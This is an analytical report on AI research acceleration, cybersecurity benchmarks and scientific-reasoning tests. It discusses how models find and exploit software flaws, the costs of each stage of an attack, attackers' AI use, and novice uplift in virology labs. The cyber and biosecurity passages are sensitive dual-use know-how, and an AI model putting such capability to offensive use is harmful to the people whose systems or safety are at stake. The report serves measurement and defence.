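Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier pace of improvement, and training compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

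Cotra then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally for finding better methods. With compute fixed, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup, which is 4 to 9. Greenblatt's exponents give similar results, with 5.3 times the labour for a speedup of 2.5 and 7.4 times for a speedup of 3. These figures are higher than the 3.5 in the table because the table doubles only the improvement in methods, while Cotra's calculation doubles the improvement in the models.

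Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need more and more help. Cotra roughly estimates that they need ten times the labour today. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Staff may overestimate their own gains, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Cotra's figure also falls if research compute has grown faster than before. If both labour and compute rise, a twofold to threefold speedup in methods needs only two to three times as much of each.

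There is also some tension with Anthropic's 26%. A tenfold gain in labour on the same work would mean AI had removed 90% of the human time. If Claude leads only about a quarter of the work, it would have to save most of the time on the rest too. That could be true of engineers who direct several agents at once, and Claude may have taken on more of the work since August. The staff's figure of 12 may also include work they would never have done by hand. The earlier dashboard example suggests that including such work would inflate the figure.

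A claim like "ten times as productive" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an earlier claimed fourfold gain. Under its definition, AI tools give a fourfold speedup if Anthropic would be indifferent between having them and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without them, meetings and thinking included. This is much more demanding than having four times as many employees, because a larger team has to coordinate and can't finish sequential steps any sooner. When Redwood published the post, its author thought a fourfold gain by this definition was very unlikely.

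Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Forecasts made without access to a company's internal data may therefore have been too low as well as too high.

### Why agents finish shorter tasks at work than in tests

Naam makes the main argument that AI is much less capable inside these companies than benchmarks suggest. He compared two time horizons at an 80% success rate. One comes from internal records of tasks that people gave to agents at OpenAI and Google (Google published its data with its Gemini 4 Argon model). The other is an extrapolation that converts a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR time horizon.

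For matching models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 1, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

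Part of the gap comes from the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their 50% horizon is probably near two hours. In METR's tests, the best public models have a 50% horizon of several working days. At the 50% standard, the horizon is still much longer in tests than in real work, but the ratio is closer to ten than to a hundred.

The mix of tasks helps explain why an 80% success rate is so hard to reach. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are checks and half are difficult coding tasks, and that agents succeed at 90% of the checks and 30% of the coding tasks. Their overall success rate would be 60% at every length, so they would have no 80% horizon, even though researchers could safely give them checks of any length. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, whereas researchers often leave out details about their company's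 systems that the agent then has to work out.

The trend in success rates depends partly on which tasks researchers give to agents. As agents improve, researchers give them harder and vaguer work, a shift that OpenAI reports. The success rate for three-hour tasks could then stay flat while the agents get much better, because the three-hour tasks from October would be harder and vaguer than those from June. The records can also overstate how well agents would do across all research, if researchers do the tasks they expect an agent to fail themselves.

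Another reply, which Naam addresses in an addendum, is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a speedup that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of an effect that was only noise. If 15% of tasks have no solution, an agent needs to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% have none, no agent can reach 80%. METR's test tasks, by contrast, are supposed to be possible. Critics also told Naam that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

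These replies cast more doubt on the exact ratios than on the main point. Anyone who takes a benchmark horizon as the length of task a researcher can delegate without supervision will be badly wrong. But the internal horizon counts only work that agents finish alone, so it is little help in estimating how much time agents save when people steer them.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, draws on the same METR trend as Naam but reaches a very different view, and its recent updates still project explosive AI progress fairly soon. Evidence from inside the companies puts actual progress well behind the group's original scenario or somewhat ahead of it, depending on the measure. Naam calculates that the scenario's task horizons are more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's records. Mowshowitz instead compares the scenario with METR's estimate of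 research speed at Anthropic, and finds progress several months ahead of the scenario.

Both comparisons can be right. Agents that reliably do thousands of short tasks a day, with people choosing the tasks and correcting mistakes, could double the speed of research. For the acceleration to continue until people are no longer needed, AI would also have to do the long, vague tasks that agents now mostly fail to finish alone. The slow growth Naam reports between June and October is the more worrying sign for the AI Futures Project's forecast that this will happen, although four months of data with a changing mix of tasks is weak evidence.

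### Measuring the research loop itself

Anthropic proposes that companies track the share of work that AI leads, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the companies allocate computing power. Data on computing power would help a lot in settling the attribution dispute if companies reported research compute separately from training and from serving customers, and included figures from before October 2025 for comparison.

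OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. Naam thinks this kind of openness is overdue, given how much Anthropic removed from METR's report.

A developer could also time the loop directly by recording the dates when a researcher proposes an improvement and when it enters the training of a main model, along with how much computing power it saves there. More code and more experiments would count only if they led to larger savings or shorter gaps between those dates. These records would reveal which ideas the developer is working on, so it would probably have to give them to auditors or a government agency first and publish only totals.

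## What do cybersecurity scores say about attacks and defence?

AI models are now good at finding flaws in software and at attacking simulated company networks. The number of publicly recorded flaws has more than doubled in a year, largely because of AI, and repairs haven't kept pace everywhere. It isn't yet clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. The ability to find flaws can help both, because they have to find a flaw before they can exploit it (use it to make a system do something its owner doesn't want) or fix it.

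### From puzzles to company networks

The Cybench puzzles that Zhang and colleagues collected test whether a model can exploit a weakness deliberately built into a small system. *CyberGym* (2025) uses real software, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. The model gets the code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. In 2025 the best combination of model and tools succeeded about 20% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models now succeed over 85% of the time.

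A maintainer may need to trigger a flaw to confirm a bug report, and an attacker could do the same after reading a public notice. But triggering a flaw is only part of an attack, because modern systems have defences that limit the damage. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether models can get past such defences, using 898 cases based on real flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the defender's work. It has 920 flaws from 139 projects, and the model has to find a flaw, prove it is real and write a repair.

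The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

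Zero Energy, a newer range, has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

| Test | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding and exploiting a weakness on a small system | Practice at finding weaknesses |
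| CyberGym | A first step from a public notice towards an attack | Confirming a reported flaw |
| ExploitGym | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | Judging how serious a flaw is |
| CyberGym-E2E | Finding a flaw | Finding, confirming and repairing a flaw |
| AISI's ranges | Carrying out a long attack across a network | Rehearsing an attack on one's own network |

None of these tests covers installing a repair on all the machines that need it.

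AISI also estimates time horizons from a set of shorter tasks, at an 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, so AISI can no longer use the task set to find the model's limit.

These horizons understate what the models can do, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks even more would help. The Zero Energy result may overstate what a member of the public could do with the same models, since AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled.

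### Which stages of an attack cost the most?

These results don't measure how much cheaper a real attack becomes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this. The Google DeepMind team argues that the main danger is AI making the expensive stages of an attack cheap, because their cost has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

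The framework has four steps. First, the researchers choose a set of typical attacks, using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then divide each attack into seven standard stages and look for the bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, skill or money. Next, they design tests for those stages. Finally, they run the tests and estimate how far a model reduces the time, skill or money an attacker needs. The estimate is based on the model's speed and reliability, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets.

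To find the bottlenecks, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts estimated how many days a typical colleague would need for each stage without AI, and what the attacker would have to buy. The researchers valued the expert's time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

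| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools for the attack | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 |
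| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes disruption | 17.6% | 5 |

These shares are rough, since only one or two experts estimated the costs of each attack. A single case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the share for the last stage from 11.0% to 17.6%. Criminals who are less skilled than Google's experts, or who buy ready-made tools, would also have different costs.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date. It solved 11 of 50 unpublished puzzles, with success rates of 40% on avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that existing tests paid too little attention to stages such as reconnaissance and to staying hidden.

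### How can equal scores have different effects?

Suppose a test has ten weaponization tasks and ten installation tasks. One model solves only the weaponization tasks and another solves only the installation tasks, so both score 50%. If each model removes the whole cost of the stage it is good at, the average shares in the table imply that the first cuts the cost of an attack by 36% and the second by 3%.

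How much a model saves an attacker also depends on the number of victims. Suppose an attack costs $60,000 to prepare and $4,000 per victim to carry out. The table shows what an attacker would save with a model that cuts one of these costs by 90%.

| Cost that falls by 90% | Saving with 1 victim | Saving with 100 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 84% | 12% |
| Work on each victim | 6% | 78% |

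A spy agency with one target would therefore gain most from the first kind of model, and a criminal group with hundreds of targets from the second. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks from AI that increases the speed and scale of attacks.

Recent evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is consistent with AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

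The NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The top benchmark score may therefore matter less to these attackers than the score of the best model they can easily get.

The target's defences also affect what a score means. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, about the rate Mythos Preview achieved on Cooling Tower, and the attempts are independent. If nobody notices the failures, the attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out the first time they notice one, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 46%. If they notice every failure, it falls to 30%.

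Real networks vary just as much. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. These incidents show that success in a simulation can carry over to real systems, but they don't show how often it would against a well-defended company.

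### Where does the defender's loop slow down?

AI has had its clearest effect on finding flaws, the first of the four steps in the defender's loop (find, triage, fix and install). Each publicly recorded software flaw gets an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by November 13. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150, according to another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching.

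The pace of new entries has risen sharply since the summer. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,000 a month. Comparing that count with VulnCheck's total suggests about 17,000 a month since then. But Zero Day Clock cautions that more organisations can now issue entries, so some of the long-term growth comes from better record-keeping.

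Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, and KIberblick reports that this share has stayed stable. The number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too, from 670 for 2025 to roughly 1,400 for 2026 so far. The 2026 figure could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

Because few flaws lead to attacks, defenders gain a lot from knowing which ones to fix first. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends considering evidence of exploitation, which systems are exposed and the possible harm to the business, as well as severity scores. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and its staff can fix 100 in time. If staff chose at random, they would fix an average of 1.4 of the 14. A model that ranked 12 of the 14 among the first 100 to fix would help the company far more than one that found another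 1,000 flaws.

**Triage.** In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, finding flaws has sped up much more than the later steps. Since April 2026, partners have used the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and tracks some of them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the figures for November 2.

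| Status | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, then marked as duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Listed and not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The first bottleneck was triage. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, and the company said human checking was holding it back. It then began offering a scanner that leaves triage to maintainers, and sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every report. This moved much of the checking from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers without making it faster.

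Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says 19 of the first 34 were not security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a decision, so 24% of the 25 he had decided on were real. Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are real, and VulnCheck questions how that rate accounts for duplicates and withdrawn findings.

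The share of a scanner's reports that are correct can vary widely between projects. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags one in every thousand sound pieces of code. In a project with 10,000 pieces of code and 100 flaws, it reports about 90 real flaws and 10 false alarms, so 90% of its reports are correct. In a carefully maintained project of the same size with only three flaws, it still raises about 10 false alarms but finds an average of 2.7 real flaws, so only about 21% of its reports are correct. A scanner's accuracy on one set of projects can therefore be a poor guide to how much work it will create for another.

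Of the flaws listed in the ledger that Anthropic has reported to maintainers, only about 4% are marked as fixed. Between September 8 and November 2, the company added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger, but the number of fixes rose by only 15. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,866 reported flaws would take almost 50 years.

The ledger probably lags behind the real number of fixes. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates it only in infrequent batches, and has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software. The 217 fixes are therefore a poor measure of the whole programme's effect, but they are still some evidence that many open-source projects can't keep up.

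Some large projects fix flaws much faster. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

AI can write fixes too, but a fix that looks right may leave the flaw exploitable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few repairs met this standard. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause, much like the code maintainers rejected in METR's merge study.

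The six flaws were unusually difficult, so the models would probably do better on routine repairs. Stronger models have also appeared since. People write incomplete fixes too, and the CyberGym project found 18 earlier examples.

### Faster attacks and rushed repairs

A security patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, and publishing it can also help attackers. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a warning from Google that attackers use language models to study patches and work out which flaws they repair.

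The time defenders have to install a fix was already shrinking in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives figures from the security firm Rapid7. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and an attack may start well before the listing.

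The catalogue also misses some attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of a widely used medical records system that VulnCheck set up to attract attackers. Five of the system's flaws received CVE numbers on November 8, and attackers began exploiting them within 24 hours. By early December, none of the system's flaws had appeared in the government's catalogue.

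Defenders are much slower. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a Moody's finding that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

Faster attacks increase exposure proportionally more for companies that install fixes quickly. Suppose attackers used to start exploiting a flaw five days after it was published and now start after one. A company that takes 30 days to install the fix was exposed for 25 days and is now exposed for 29, which is only 16% longer. A company that takes four days used to be safe and is now exposed for three days, though it is still much safer than the slower company.

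To become safe again, that company would have to install fixes within a day, leaving little time to test them. A faulty update can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. In November 2026, a series of outages affected organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA). Banks and the NSA reportedly linked outages to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

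The public evidence is strongest for the NSA. AI had recently helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to restart after staff patched those flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that its network went down during scheduled maintenance.

The case is weaker for the other outages. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI hadn't caused its outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

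### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers gain if AI finds flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if a tool crashes a system, but a company whose automatic repair crashes its own system may have to stop serving customers. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, says AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

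Defenders have a different advantage. One good repair protects every machine that installs it for as long as the software stays in use, while an attacker has to work on each new target. As models fix old flaws, it should get harder for attackers to find new ways in.

Records from most of 2026 suggest that AI helped defenders more than attackers. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By November, attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic. This figure covers only flaws with public entries, so it provides little evidence about the danger from flaws still waiting for a fix.

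Attackers also get poor material from AI. VulnCheck reviews code that people post online as working attacks. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that AI has increased the number of these postings, but that VulnCheck most often rejects one because it contains no attack code.

The evidence has since become less reassuring. In September, software makers were issuing record numbers of patches, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation, though the NCSC's head warned that incidents could soon reach unprecedented levels. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

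Some of those attacks may have replaced ones that people would have carried out without AI, so the total number of attacks could have grown less. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in leading models changes the risks for every organisation.

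The balance between attack and defence depends heavily on repair, as a simple example shows. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and its maintainers find and fix 100 a month. They finish in ten months, and the average flaw survives for five. If AI doubles the rate of finding but the maintainers can still fix only 100 a month, the average flaw stays hidden for 2.5 months and then waits another 2.5 for a repair. It still survives for five months, and the last repair still comes after ten.

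| Found per month | Fixed per month | Average time hidden | Average wait for a fix | Last repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 months | None | Month 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | Month 10 |
| 200 | 200 | 2.5 months | None | Month 5 |

Finding flaws faster without fixing them faster still helps, because maintainers can repair the most dangerous ones first. But it also creates a long list of known, unrepaired flaws that could leak. If fixing speeds up as well, the average flaw lasts half as long.

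The example leaves out new flaws. Programmers with AI write far more code, and if that code contains enough mistakes, the flaws will never run out. It also leaves out the time it takes to install fixes, which could delay the benefit by months even if the maintainers fixed everything at once. Defenders could therefore face more danger for a year or two and still end up with safer software.

### What data would settle the question?

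For each flaw, the most useful record would give the dates of discovery, confirmation, the first known attack and the release of a fix, and the date by which most affected machines had the fix installed. Finding flaws faster should help a lot if most attacks use flaws that defenders have never seen, but if most use flaws that defenders know about and haven't repaired, finding more will do little good until repairs speed up.

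A second kind of data would show whether the supply of old flaws is running out. Researchers could have two teams search the same code independently and count how many flaws both of them find. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch carry marks:

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / flaws both teams found

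If one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is 200. The teams have found 140 of these, so about 60 remain. If only four are the same, the estimate is 2,000, and fixing everything the teams found would still leave about 1,800 for attackers to find. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams will find the easy ones, so the real total is probably higher. But attackers will tend to find the easy flaws too, so those are especially worth fixing.

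The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, so searches may be starting to overlap. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that findings sit so long that other people find and fix the flaws first. That is a criticism of Anthropic's speed, but it also suggests that different searchers keep finding the same flaws, as the defenders' case requires. To use the duplicates as evidence, researchers would need to know how many came from outside searchers and how many from Anthropic's models finding the same flaw twice.

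Repeated scans would also help. The software is becoming safer if each new model finds fewer serious flaws in code that has changed only through repairs. If the number stays the same, defenders are only keeping up with the newest model's ability to find flaws.

Finally, somebody would have to count the harm. A fixed group of organisations could report every successful attack each month, including what it cost, whether the attackers used AI and whether a fix was already available. The total would show whether AI is causing more harm or only changing how attackers work. The same organisations could also report outages from faulty updates, so that the harm from patching too fast could be compared with the harm from patching too slowly.

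## Do scientific-reasoning scores predict faster discovery?

So far, high scores on tests of scientific reasoning have predicted progress in mathematics much better than progress in laboratory science. A computer can check a proof written as code, but a biologist has to run an experiment, and a drug company has to wait to see how patients respond. In 2025, leading models outscored expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. Yet in a large trial that year, novices with access to such models completed a core set of laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them.

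### What the science tests ask

GPQA, the multiple-choice test, has become too easy for leading models. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored only 39% when the test came out in November 2023. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of model ability this September.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built FrontierScience as a harder test in two parts. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad part, which has short problems with a single answer. One problem is to find where a small body can stay at rest relative to two larger ones that orbit each other. Working scientists wrote the Research part, whose open-ended problems should take a researcher at least three to five hours. One of these is to explain how replacing certain atoms in a pigment molecule affects its structure, colour and reactions.

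For each Research problem, an expert wrote a ten-point rubric listing what a good answer should contain. GPT-5 grades the answers, and an answer with at least seven points counts as a success. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part. Both scores are about a year old. OpenAI discarded or rewrote draft problems that its own models solved, so the scores understate how much of this kind of work the models could do.

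The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong, and 172 of them need images. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the solver has to pick out every true one, so a person guessing on a question with five statements would be right about once in 32 tries. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a whole project.

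Some newer tests cover whole research workflows. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), an AI developer's report on its own model, describes a set of 97 tasks in fields such as chemistry and medical imaging. A model passes a task only if it meets every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, both using coding tools, each passed 20.6% of the tasks. This marking may make the models look less useful than they are, since a scientist could often complete what the model missed.

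In more recent rankings from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research workflows, and comes second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of physics reasoning.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models' knowledge helps people with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the rest of the internet, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who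 judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is one person and is not statistically significant.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the others reached 21 of those steps.

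After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could modestly reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it.

The trial could easily have missed a useful effect on the main measure because so few people in either group finished. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Completion rates in both groups were lower than the researchers had planned for (18.8% without models and 40.4% with them) and lower than a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected (12% and 27%).

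Measuring only whether people complete a whole set of tasks can also hide progress on one of them. Suppose a tenth of the people who complete the cell culture task also complete the other two. Raising success at cell culture from 55% to 69% would then raise completion of the whole set from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial with 153 people has almost no chance of detecting such a small change.

The models are also more than a year out of date, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end of the trial. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never sent a model an image. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

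### Why the same models helped much more on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit for work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks, some with models from the same period and some without, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy itself rose less, by a factor of about 3.4.

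On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models even beat the experts, who scored 22.2% with the internet but no AI.

| What novices did | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions from the Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% right | 27.7% right |
| Worked on all the computer-based tasks | about 5% right | just over 17% right |
| Completed the cell culture task in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
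| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

One reason for the difference is that a model can answer a written question by itself. About 80% of the novices with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, participants still had to do the work by hand and judge by eye whether it was going well. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show techniques that are hard to describe in words.

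Wrong advice may also do more harm in a laboratory than on a test, because it can waste days of work instead of making one answer wrong. Models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task, and novices couldn't reliably recognise them. The model group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

People can also fail to get the best out of a model on computer-based tasks. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. Many participants checked the models' answers, and some may have rejected good ones. A model's own score can therefore be a poor estimate of what a novice will achieve with it.

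The benefit of using a model also depends on what information people already have. In one computer-based task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the paper the task was based on. Those without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, which suggests that much of the usual benefit comes from help with finding information. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help.

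Both studies test whether a model can make up for missing training. This matters for biosecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. But most discoveries come from trained scientists, who may gain more from a model than novices do because they can recognise bad advice, or may gain less, like the experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial, because they already know the standard techniques.

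Some newer tests are designed to be closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, so they may have missed the failed experiments and ambiguous images that biologists routinely see. Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, describes a similar troubleshooting test from the software company Benchling that drew on thousands of real experiments. These tests should better show how useful a model is as an adviser, but they still don't require it to do the physical work.

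### Where the time goes

How much a better adviser speeds up discovery depends on how long each idea takes to test. In each of the three invented projects in the table, a model makes thinking ten times as fast and changes nothing else. Thinking includes choosing an idea, planning the test and interpreting the result, and testing includes any waiting.

| Project | Thinking | Testing | Total before | Total after | Speedup |
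|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a computer can check | 60 days | 1 day | 61 days | 7 days | 8.7× |
| Round of laboratory experiments | 5 days | 15 days | 20 days | 15.5 days | 1.3× |
| New drug | 1 year | 11 years | 12 years | 11.1 years | 1.1× |

Real projects vary. Some proofs take months to check, and some experiments take an hour. The table also leaves out the possibility that a model has better ideas, which would reduce the number of rounds.

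### Mathematics: 372 results at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. They consider at least three of the results important enough for a Fields Medal.

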